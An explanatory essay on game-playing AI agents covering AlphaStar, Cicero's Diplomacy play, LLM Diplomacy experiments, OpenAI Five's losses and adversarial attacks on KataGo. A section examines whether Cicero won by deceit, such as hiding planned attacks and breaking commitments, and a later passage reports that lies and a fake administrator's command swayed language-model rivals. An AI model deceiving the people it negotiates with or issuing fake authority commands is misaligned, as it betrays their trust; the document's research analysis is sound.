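- **Main agents**, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past members of the league. The remaining 15% went to old opponents they had forgotten how to beat and to exploiters that had found their weaknesses.
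- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, tried only to beat the main agents. After finding a strategy that won more than 70% of games against all three, or running out of time, an exploiter joined the league as a frozen opponent. Its successor started again from the imitation agent.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

When main agents played past members of the league, they met difficult opponents more often than easy ones. The training program chose each opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x) raised to some power, where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent. With a power of 2, an opponent that the agent beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01 and one that it beats 20% of the time has a weight of 0.64, so the agent plays the harder opponent 64 times as often. An opponent that the agent always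 beats has a weight of zero.

This arrangement can teach an agent how much it can safely invest. If a main agent builds too many workers and too few soldiers, an exploiter only has to learn the early attack that punishes this. The main agent then plays against that attack until it can survive it. DeepMind's second post, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), compares exploiters to a friend who practices one strategy to expose a player's flaws, without trying to beat everyone else.

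In a smaller experiment, adding exploiters made the main agents stronger. Main agents trained without them reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Under the rating model Vinyals and colleagues used, the total gain of 284 points is enough to win about three in four games against the agents trained without exploiters.

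In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues also counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so they were mostly improving rather than cycling through the same strategies.

The December 2018 agents came from an earlier 14-day league in which each agent had its own goal, such as beating a particular rival or building more of a certain unit. DeepMind reports that the agents shifted from early attacks to stronger economies during training. A plausible explanation is that they learned to defend themselves. The league also included agents that sacrificed two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the enemy's workers. Spare workers would have been especially useful against such opponents, perhaps more so than against people.

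### Whether macro or micro won the games

In its January post, DeepMind credited the ten wins to better macro and micro decisions, not to faster clicking or reactions. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It took about 350 milliseconds to respond to what it observed. DeepMind later added that keyboard settings that repeat commands had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

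A player's average action rate over a game doesn't show how many useful actions the player makes during a fight. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, compared short bursts of activity in the five games against MaNa with 15 games between professionals. In the second game, MaNa's peak rate over five seconds was 615 actions per minute, against 495 for AlphaStar. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak during combat, when nearly every action was useful.

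Korzekwa found that professionals playing each other usually reached 200 to 350 actions per minute in bursts during combat. After excluding repeated clicks and economic orders, he found no clear case above about 450. AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more in each of its wins over MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, although he thought the question was harder than many critics suggested. Sorting useful actions from useless ones requires judgement, and he looked at only a sample of bursts.

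AlphaStar's limits allowed these bursts. Irpan reports that it could average at most 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, or 50 actions. It could use most of those 50 in a single second. Viewers saw the game's counter reach 900 and even 1,500 actions per minute, partly because the counter can count one of the agent's actions several times.

The speed was especially valuable with Stalkers, Protoss soldiers that shoot from a distance and can learn to teleport a short way. A wounded Stalker can teleport out of range while the others keep shooting, then return to the fight. Immortals, another Protoss unit, normally beat Stalkers, but in the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar wore down his Immortals with repeated Stalker attacks and destroyed them all in the fight that won the game. Irpan described three groups of Stalkers attacking and retreating at the same time.

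Lanchester's law shows roughly how much such control matters. If two groups of ten soldiers fight and good control makes each soldier in one group 20% more effective, that group wins with about four left. But numbers matter more than control, because a group's strength grows with the square of its size. Ten soldiers would each have to be 69% more effective to draw against 13. A player with a better economy can therefore compensate for worse control, up to a point.

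Speed alone could not have been enough. Vinyals and colleagues note that earlier StarCraft programs performed tens of thousands of actions per minute and still could not beat even strong amateurs. Irpan was impressed by AlphaStar's judgement of when to attack and when to retreat, which depends on the positions and types of units as well as on speed. But he also thought that its strategy of building so many Stalkers might work only with superhuman control. If so, AlphaStar's choice of what to build depended on how well it could fight, and there may be no clear answer to how many wins came from macro alone.

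The December version also saw everything its units could see at once, without moving a camera. This saved actions and made it easier to fight in several places at the same time. When MaNa tried to sneak in invisible soldiers called Dark Templar, as soon as they came into range AlphaStar began building units that could detect them. DeepMind trained another version that had to move a camera, and its internal rating was almost as high. But a prototype with this restriction lost a live game to MaNa, so the rating may have understated the disadvantage of using a camera.

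### AlphaStar under tighter limits

For the October version, DeepMind changed both the view and the limit on actions.

| | December 2018 matches | Final version, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| View | Everything its units could see | Full detail only within a movable camera view |
| Most actions in five seconds | 50 | 22, including camera movements |
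| Human opponents | TLO and MaNa | Anonymous online opponents |
| Result | Won 10–0 | Rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg |

The two limits may count actions slightly differently, but the later one was clearly stricter. According to the game's counter, AlphaStar's Protoss agent averaged 205 actions per minute online and never exceeded 621. Its human opponents averaged 234 and reached 1,814, though some human actions do nothing useful. TLO, who advised DeepMind and co-wrote the paper, said the agent's control was precise but no longer felt superhuman. When he attacked in several places at once, it sometimes missed something.

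AlphaStar therefore remained a very strong player without its most obvious advantages in speed and vision. To check their rating method, Vinyals and colleagues also rated TLO from his 200 most recent online games and got 6,334. By their formula, AlphaStar's Protoss agent would win about 46% of games against a player with that rating, and its Zerg agent about 19%. That is professional strength with Protoss, but short of the December version's 10–0 record.

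DeepMind had estimated the rating of the version that beat MaNa at nearly 7,000, so the tighter limits may have lowered AlphaStar's rating by several hundred points. The two ratings are hard to compare, though, because the estimate came from games inside DeepMind's own league and the later version had to learn more maps and opponents.

In a more controlled experiment, Vinyals and colleagues varied only the limit on how many actions agents could take. They trained the agents on one map, with Protoss on both sides and no exploiters. Agents with a lower limit performed significantly worse than those with the normal one. Agents with a higher limit also performed worse, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that an agent that can act faster may spend more of its training refining micro and less learning different strategies.

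Agents allowed more actions did not do better, which suggests that speed alone did not make AlphaStar strong. Agents with lower limits did worse, but this does not show that unit control was decisive, because a player also needs actions to build workers, scout and run several bases. The training runs were also short, so the faster agents might have caught up with more training. All these agents played against other programs, and extra speed could help much more against a person, who cannot match it.

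## Cicero, tactics and negotiation among seven rivals

A Diplomacy player who gets ahead has six opponents, most of whom may be fighting someone else, whereas a StarCraft II player has only one, who was trying to win all along. If the six keep fighting each other, the lead can grow quickly, but if they join forces against the leader, it can disappear. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, did well against people in two studies. Its success could have come from better tactics, better negotiation or both.

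Each game year has two turns for moving units, followed by a winter turn in which players add or remove units to match the number of centres they hold. Suppose two neighbours have five centres and five units each. If one takes a centre from the other, it can build a sixth unit, while its neighbour has to disband one. The balance is then 6–4, which makes the next capture easier.

The other players can cancel a leader's advantage by working together. If one player has 10 centres and the other six have 4 each, the leader has more units than any two rivals together but fewer than any three. Even a leader with 17 centres, one short of victory, faces rivals with 17 between them. Equal support on both sides usually produces a standoff in which nobody moves, so rivals who coordinated perfectly might hold out. But some of their units may be too far away to help. The rivals also have to trust each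 other enough to leave borders unguarded, and each would rather let somebody else do the fighting.

In the earlier model of feedback, this means that k can change during a game. It is positive while the rivals fight each other and turns negative once enough of them unite against the leader, as states sometimes do against a rising power. A lead is therefore worth more if it does not alarm the other players.

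The scoring in Cicero's online league let a player benefit from a lead without reaching the 18 centres needed to win. Games stopped after eight game years. If nobody had won by then, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. A player with 10 centres against six rivals with 4 each would hold 29% of the centres but receive 51% of the score.

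### How Cicero plays a turn

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained Cicero on a dataset of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included the players' messages, almost 13 million in all.

Cicero begins a turn by predicting what everyone will do. An imitation model, trained on the human games, estimates how likely each set of orders is, given the board and the conversation so far. Used alone, this model is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which the model gave England a 94% chance of shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had never agreed to this. The model now gave an 85% chance that the army would go to Belgium. In human games, people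 usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model treated the message as evidence of one.

Cicero corrects these predictions by assuming that players also care about their scores. It predicts that a player will choose an action with a probability proportional to

τ · e^(Q/λ)

where τ is the action's probability under the imitation model and Q is the score the player can expect from it. The setting λ determines how closely the prediction stays to ordinary human play. Suppose people in some position choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, although B is worth two percentage points more of the final score. With λ = 0.1, the formula predicts B only 12% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it predicts B 45% of the time. Cicero uses a range of values, because some players follow habit and others calculate.

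The value of a move depends on what the other players do, so Cicero repeats the calculation and averages the results. It predicts each player's orders separately, using only its conversation with that player. If Cicero and Italy are planning to attack Austria, for example, Cicero must predict Austria's orders on the assumption that Austria does not know about the plan. Cicero also cannot see deals between its rivals, so it samples 1,000 combinations of their orders and gives more weight to those that look coordinated.

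Cicero then chooses the orders that give it the best expected score against these predictions, with a slight preference for moves a human might make. For this choice, λ is only 0.003. In the example, Cicero would play B if B was worth at least 0.7 percentage points more than A.

The expected scores come from a network trained through self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues had found that an agent trained through ordinary self-play was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, because it had learned habits that potential allies did not expect. During Cicero's self-play, they therefore penalized moves that strayed too far from human play.

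To write a message, Cicero gives a language model a plan for itself and a plan for the recipient. Its own plan is the set of orders it currently intends to give. For the recipient's plan, it picks the orders that would help Cicero most from those the recipient might plausibly give. If the plans have Cicero moving into Bulgaria with Italy's support, the message to Italy might ask for that support. Expert players judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that was given neither the plans nor the board state.

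Several filters then check each message. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and in games with people they rejected 53% of the language model's messages. Another filter removes messages that seem to contradict Cicero's planned orders. A third estimates how each message would change the recipient's behavior. It compares eight candidate messages, and if their estimated effects on Cicero's score differ enough, it discards the worst three. This helps stop Cicero from warning a player it is about to attack.

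Cicero makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message. In one example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero, playing France, offers to end a long fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, so it pulls back its fleet and moves its armies away from the coast. If England refuses, Cicero attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies where they are. If England agrees but asks Cicero to leave two coastal provinces empty, Cicero pulls back the fleet and keeps the armies on guard. When time runs out, it submits its latest plan.

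Cicero considers only how a conversation will affect the current turn, so it ignores that a broken promise might make it lose an ally several years later.

### The 2022 league results

Cicero played its 40 league games between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game took less than two hours. Cicero scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. The second figure follows from the first, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and the six human players share whatever Cicero does not get. Any player who averages more than 25% will therefore have more than double the average score of the other six.

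The squared scoring also makes the difference look larger than it was on the board. If Cicero's six rivals held equal numbers of centres, Cicero would score 25.8% with only about 6.6 centres to their 4.6 each. Rivals are rarely so even, so its typical lead was probably somewhat larger, but a lead of a few centres was enough to double its score.

Cicero ranked tenth among 83 players in the full list of scores from Brown and colleagues. Six of the nine players above it had played only once, so a single good game could give them a very high average. Among the 46 who played more than once, Cicero came fourth. One person averaged 35%, well above Cicero, though over a small sample of 11 games. Cicero also came first in a tournament with 21 participants, which ranked players by the average of their best three games.

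During these games, Cicero's opponents did not know that one player was a program. The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but the researchers identified Cicero only after the study. If the other players had known, they might have formed a coalition against it. In earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy that bans messages, several people said they had tried to identify Meta's agent so they could attack it. They often failed, because it was hard to tell the agent from a person without conversation.

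### How much the messages helped

Tactics alone can be enough when players can't talk. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player and co-author of the Cicero paper. He describes a game played by Diplodocus, Meta's agent for the version of Diplomacy without messages. Diplodocus entered one of Austria's home centres early, which players often treat as an act of war. Experienced human players usually avoided such moves, but Diplodocus finished the game in an extremely strong position.

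An agent that doesn't negotiate is at a disadvantage when the other players can. Brown and colleagues tested this by putting one agent in a game with six copies of another, and ran 280 games for each pairing. An equal share of the score among the seven players would be 14.3%.

| Agent being tested | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
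| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |

The imitation agents chose their moves by copying people, without planning ahead. Cicero had better tactics, but when it played against these agents without messages, it scored less than an equal share, which is 14.3% in a seven-player game. Diplodocus scored only slightly higher than Cicero, at 11.3%.

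How often Cicero wrote seemed to matter much more than what it wrote. Without the plans and filters that controlled its messages, the talkative version scored 52.0%, slightly more than with them. In human games, people send many friendly messages to players they are cooperating with. The imitation agents had learned this association and cooperated with anyone who sent a lot of messages. People are probably harder to win over. Copies of Cicero were too, and sending four times as many messages raised the score against them by only 1.4 percentage points. Even so, an agent that neither sent nor read messages scored about a quarter less than an ordinary Cicero against the same opponents.

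Brown and colleagues also looked for signs of cooperation in the 40 league games by counting how often Cicero and another player successfully coordinated a supported move. This happened 2.6 times a game, compared with 3.5 for human players. Cicero's figure would have been 2.1 if it had submitted the orders it planned at the start of each turn, before that turn's conversation. This comparison leaves out any goodwill Cicero had built up in earlier turns, so it probably understates the value of conversation.

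Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to separate the value of meaningful messages from the value of playing well. They ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, and in each game only three copies could send messages. Those three used ordinary language in 60 games, only statements about moves in another 60, and random messages from old games in the remaining 60.

The best kind of message, statements about moves, added an estimated 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Starting as France instead of Russia, a power of average strength, added an estimated 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6), about 14 times as much.

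Within the interval, meaningful messages could still be worth almost a whole centre, which is a lot when the average player has fewer than five. The comparison with random messages also differs from the one by Brown and colleagues, whose agent neither sent messages nor used those it received. This may explain why the two studies disagree about how much communication is worth among copies of Cicero.

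Neither experiment can show how much Cicero gained from talking to people. Copies of Cicero use the same models to predict each other, so they can often predict each other's moves without exchanging messages. They do not hold grudges, and a message affects their play only by changing their predictions for the current turn. A person might refuse to help a player who sends random messages, or remain loyal to someone who kept a promise three years earlier.

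### Twenty-four games with people

For a more direct test, Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited people from Diplomacy forums. Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The humans knew they would face a program. Games usually ended after 14 movement turns, so most wins probably went to whoever had the most centres at that point, rather than to a player with 18.

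Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, with its copies holding 99 of the 168 seats. If all the players had been equally good, Cicero would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more only about one time in a hundred. Per seat, Cicero won about 20% of the time and the human players at most 6%. Humans played France, the strongest power, in 14 of the games, which should have helped them.

The number of centres at the end shows where the difference came from.

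| Power | Human players | Cicero | Cicero's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Cicero did better than human players with every power, but Austria and Turkey account for two-thirds of its total advantage. Humans playing these two powers finished with an average of about one centre, so many of them must have lost all or nearly all of their centres. Positive feedback could turn a modest difference in skill into such a result.

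Wongkamjan and colleagues instead think people kept up with Cicero when playing powers that need careful coordination of armies and fleets, such as Italy, and fell behind with powers that need less, such as Austria. There is too little data to choose between these explanations. The 69 human seats were spread over seven powers, so most of the averages come from about ten games, and people played England only five times.

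These games also provide little evidence about whether people could unite against Cicero. People could often recognize it, and a measure of how well they identified the copies, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. But each game had at most four people and at least three copies of Cicero. In the 2022 league, six people played against one Cicero, but they did not know it was there.

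Cicero was less persuasive than the people it beat. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if a player followed a suggestion that was not among the orders they had planned before the conversation. People and Cicero each attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages.

| Sender | Success with human players | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Human player | 21.1% | 8.6% |
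| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero partly made up for this by sending more messages, about 205 per seat in each game compared with about 107 for a human player. That works out to roughly 1.4 successful attempts per game for each copy of Cicero and 1.1 for each human player. Both numbers are small compared with the dozens of orders a player gives in 14 turns. The true numbers are probably higher, because the detection program missed about a quarter of successful attempts and could not follow long conversations.

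People may also have ignored Cicero's suggestions because they recognized it as a program, rather than because its arguments were weak. It may have been more persuasive in the 2022 league, where nobody was looking for one.

### Whether Cicero won by deceit

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's messages as largely honest and helpful to the players it was talking to. But some people concluded from its success that it was good at deceiving its opponents. Wongkamjan and colleagues quote the Washington Post, which called it "adept at negotiation and trickery".

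Cicero's design gives the charge of deceit some support. Its filter for harmful messages hides planned attacks from the victims. Cicero can also make a promise, receive a better offer from someone else and change its orders without telling the first player. Its planning system determines what it says about the current turn, but the imitation model supplies its plans for later turns. If Cicero proposes a long alliance, the proposal reflects what a person might say in that position, and Cicero may have no plan to keep it.

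The people who played against Cicero also suspected it of lying more often, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But their suspicions were unreliable. Of the 45 lies that human players admitted telling each other, the recipients caught only five.

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured broken commitments, in which a player says they will make a move and then does something else. Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages. People broke them in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. People also admitted to lying more often to Cicero than to each other, in about 5% of messages compared with 2%, perhaps because they believed Cicero would not hold a grudge.

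These rates are uncertain because the detection program had a precision of only 0.51, so about half of the broken commitments it flagged were false alarms. Cicero also sent more messages than human players, so the program flagged almost as many broken commitments per game for Cicero (about 1.3) as for a human player (about 1.4).

But more messages also mean more false alarms. In a sample that experts checked, the program wrongly flagged about 0.4% of messages that contained no broken commitment. If this rate is the same for Cicero and human players, removing the false alarms leaves about 0.5 broken commitments per game for Cicero and 1.0 for a human player. The rate may differ, because the program often misread short replies and conditional promises, which Cicero and people may not use equally often.

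The program could detect only broken promises about particular moves, which leaves a larger gap in the evidence. People often lie about alliances instead, and the program missed a case in which a human player falsely agreed to one. Cicero's least reliable statements were probably also about alliances, because it did not plan beyond the current turn.

Cicero sometimes misled people, but there is little evidence that this is why it won. If deceit had been its main advantage, it should have been good at getting people to change their orders, but it was only about half as successful at this as human players were. Its tactical strength is easier to demonstrate. When Brown and colleagues kept the system for writing messages but replaced the self-play network that estimates scores with one trained only on human games, Cicero's score against six imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

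### General language models in Diplomacy

Cicero relied on years of human games and a separate planning system. Researchers have since tested general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, without training them for Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave the models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally scored higher, although the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

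These games provide a rough measure of how rivals react to a leader. After each round of negotiation, the models rated one another from −2 (enemy) to +2 (ally). The ratings a player received typically fell as its army grew. This fits the idea that a lead provokes resistance, although an enemy rating does not necessarily lead to an attack.

OpenAI's o3 was an exception, usually building a large army while staying on good terms with the other players. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships were holding it back, because it was reluctant to take centres from its allies. They tested this by rerunning the games without negotiation, a comparison that *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also included in its Diplomacy tests. In Duffy and colleagues' scoring, each extra centre adds one point for a player who survives to the end without winning. o3 beat Kimi-K2, the other leading model, by 3.1 points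 without negotiation but by only 0.65 points with it.

The result is in the expected direction but is weak evidence. The first difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021), but the second could easily be (p = 0.79). Those p-values also imply enough random variation that the change from 3.1 to 0.65 could be chance too.

In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues tested whether a player could talk its rivals out of a coalition against it. They created a position in which all six rivals considered Turkey an enemy, then gave Turkey one round of negotiation to improve its relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey Turkey succeeded about as often as the best of these methods but improved relationship ratings by more than twice as much.

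Deceit could therefore help a language model against other language models, even if it does not explain Cicero's wins. But one small model, Mistral-Small, played all six rivals, and the researchers measured its stated attitude towards Turkey rather than its later moves. A person probably wouldn't obey a fake command, and might attack Turkey for trying it.

Other researchers are studying which kinds of messages are associated with success. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to classify messages by tactic, such as reassuring another player about their position. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hypothesizes that agents increasingly build alliances around a shared enemy as training progresses. If so, trained agents might be quicker than current ones to unite against a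 leader.

The small models that Duffy and colleagues tested rarely attacked. With simple instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 59% of the time. More aggressive instructions, which included the warning that holding still never wins, reduced this to 24%. Playing as France with the same aggressive instructions, Devstral-Small captured nearly twice as many centres and won nine games out of ten instead of three. Such aggressive play should provoke a coalition, but the rivals in these games evidently did not unite in time to stop it.

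## When strong agents are exploited or lose winning positions

OpenAI Five won about 99% of its public games in April 2019. An agent with that record might lose 1% of its games against every opponent, or it might lose every game against 1% of opponents. The second agent would be much less reliable, because anyone who copied one of those opponents could beat it repeatedly.

The event, called the OpenAI Five Arena, produced some losses of each kind. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one agent, and it invited the public to find out whether the same was true of the full team. Berner and colleagues report that 29 of the 3,193 teams beat the agent, winning 42 games in total. One team won ten in a row, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. That team caused almost a quarter of the agent's losses. The other 28 shared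 at most 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once.

A single win may come from luck or a very good game. But a team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so a team that does this was probably the favorite in each game.

### How one team kept winning

The team's players avoided the group fights in which OpenAI Five was strongest. ONE Esports reports that they spread out to attack along separate lanes and killed the agent's creeps before the creeps could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to destroy when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so even powerful heroes had trouble breaking in. The humans also used invisible heroes to damage the agent's buildings and escape. The agent was slow to defend its ancient, and the humans had bought items that helped them destroy it quickly once they reached it.

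This plan could work even if OpenAI Five was richer and better at fighting, because the agent could not easily use those advantages to destroy buildings.

OG had tried parts of the same plan less than a week earlier and lost. WIN.gg reports that one OG player chose Riki, a hero known for invisibility, while another killed creeps behind the front line. The Register (2019) quoted OG's Johan "N0tail" Sundstein as telling reporters afterwards that his team "just had to split them up and exploit their flaws". OG had only two games to get this right, while Arena teams could keep trying all weekend. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning. A team that found a good plan could therefore reuse it against an unchanged opponent.

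Some of the agent's weaknesses came from its design. On Reddit that weekend, OpenAI Dota team member nadipity explained that hand-written rules decided when heroes bought wards, items that let a team see more of the map. Certain wards also reveal invisible heroes, so these rules may have made invisibility harder to counter. The agent also lacked some information that human players have. For a long time, OpenAI's software had kept it from seeing and attacking a missile fired by the hero Gyrocopter, so more self-play could not have taught it to respond.

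ONE Esports quotes Greg Brockman as calling the scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", although he thought the agent could learn to deal with invisibility. He also told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots. The results mostly support him. The first human win came after 459 games, and 63% of the 115 players who beat the agent held Dota 2's highest rank. Irpan had predicted before the event that somebody would find an easy strategy the agent handled badly. Somebody did find a repeatable strategy, but it probably took considerable skill to carry out.

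### What AlphaStar's results leave open

MaNa's win over AlphaStar is harder to interpret. He lost all five games in December 2018, then won a live game in January 2019 against a prototype that had to move a camera. When OpenAI announced its victory over OG, it mentioned that AlphaStar had beaten professionals in private but lost live; PulseAugur's *OpenAI Five AI defeats Dota 2 world champions in historic esports match* summarizes the announcement.

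MaNa may have learned from his five defeats and found a weakness. The prototype may also have been weaker than the agents he had faced before. Even an agent that beats him 80% of the time would lose one game in five, so one game is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

AlphaStar's later online rating does not show whether opponents could exploit it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the final version's 90 rated games did not directly test for exploits. If one opponent in a hundred knew a plan that always beat AlphaStar, there would be a 40% chance that none of the 90 opponents knew it. If one did, the loss would barely affect AlphaStar's rating.

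There is some evidence that AlphaStar became more robust during training. Vinyals and colleagues found that the exploiters in its league became less successful against the main agents over time. The main agents also improved against a separate group of agents that followed particular human strategies and were not used in training. But DeepMind had built all of these opponents, and a person who could play AlphaStar hundreds of times might have found a weakness they missed.

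### How a weak player beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they describe an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo.

The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it wasn't trained to imitate KataGo. It could also query KataGo's neural network on any position, and it used that network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. A program in self-play instead assumes that its opponent will play as it does. The researchers started the adversary against early, weaker versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they switched to stronger versions and gave KataGo more search.

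Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited a scoring technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while a few of the adversary's stones were still in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead, but under the computer rules in use, the stones kept KataGo from scoring the area. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

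The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program, which exposed a real error in KataGo's judgement. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A surrounded group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Strong players constantly judge which groups are safe, because moves spent on a safe group are wasted.

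The adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones link up into a closed ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. The ring is in danger, but KataGo treats it as safe and plays elsewhere. The adversary fills the remaining empty points and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack and say a human would avoid the mistake.

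KataGo still lost most games when it ran far more simulations before each move than it needed to beat any human.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped, but at 10 million simulations one move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, which is too slow for most uses.

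The adversary plays Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. No single rating scale could account for all three results. Training the adversary to find this weakness took substantial computation, about 14% as much as training KataGo.

The attack was much easier to use than to find. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that handicap, a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

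Other people have since used the attack against several strong programs, including Leela Zero and the closed-source FineArt. They also beat SAI, which can play for points as well as for the win. Playing for points may prevent slack moves, but it does not help if the program counts a doomed group as safe.

### Why a large lead gave no protection

In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until very late. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more gradually.

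Suppose KataGo appears to lead by 60 points, but 40 of its points are stones in a ring that the opponent can capture. If the opponent captures them, KataGo loses 40 points and the opponent gains 40, so KataGo loses the game by 20. Once the ring can no longer be saved, KataGo is losing a game that it still rates as almost certainly won.

Earlier in the game, when the ring can still escape, the lead may be real. But KataGo would have to use a move to save the ring, and it estimates that the move would achieve nothing. A cautious program gives up points to remove a danger only if it detects the danger. If it doesn't, caution may make matters worse, because the program will use its moves to protect other groups.

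Search corrects this error slowly because it relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. A simulation that stops ten moves before the capture may still be scored as a comfortable win. The error becomes obvious only when a simulation reaches the capture or comes close to it. This probably explains why KataGo still lost most of its games when its search was increased from 4,096 simulations to 10 million.

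KataGo's win estimates can be accurate in ordinary games but badly wrong in positions with an endangered ring. Suppose it estimates a 99% chance of winning in each of many positions, and the estimate is right except in one position in a thousand, where an endangered ring reduces its true chance to 3%. KataGo would still win 98.9% of games from these positions overall, so someone comparing the estimates with the results would hardly notice a problem. But an opponent who could create the ring every time would almost always win.

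AlphaGo made a similar misjudgement in its fourth game against Lee Sedol, although its estimate of its winning chances fell after about eight moves. OpenAI Five correctly judged that its position was bad when an audience chose poor heroes for it. It had trained with randomly chosen heroes, so it had probably seen many weak combinations. KataGo seems to have had little useful practice with rings of stones in danger of capture.

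### Attempts to repair KataGo

To give KataGo the practice it lacked, its developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo. It then won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000.

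In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two further defenses. For the first defense, in each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. For the second, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network.

| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
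|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
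| Program with a different network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs only about 64 simulations per move to be superhuman, so it is superhuman in all of these settings.

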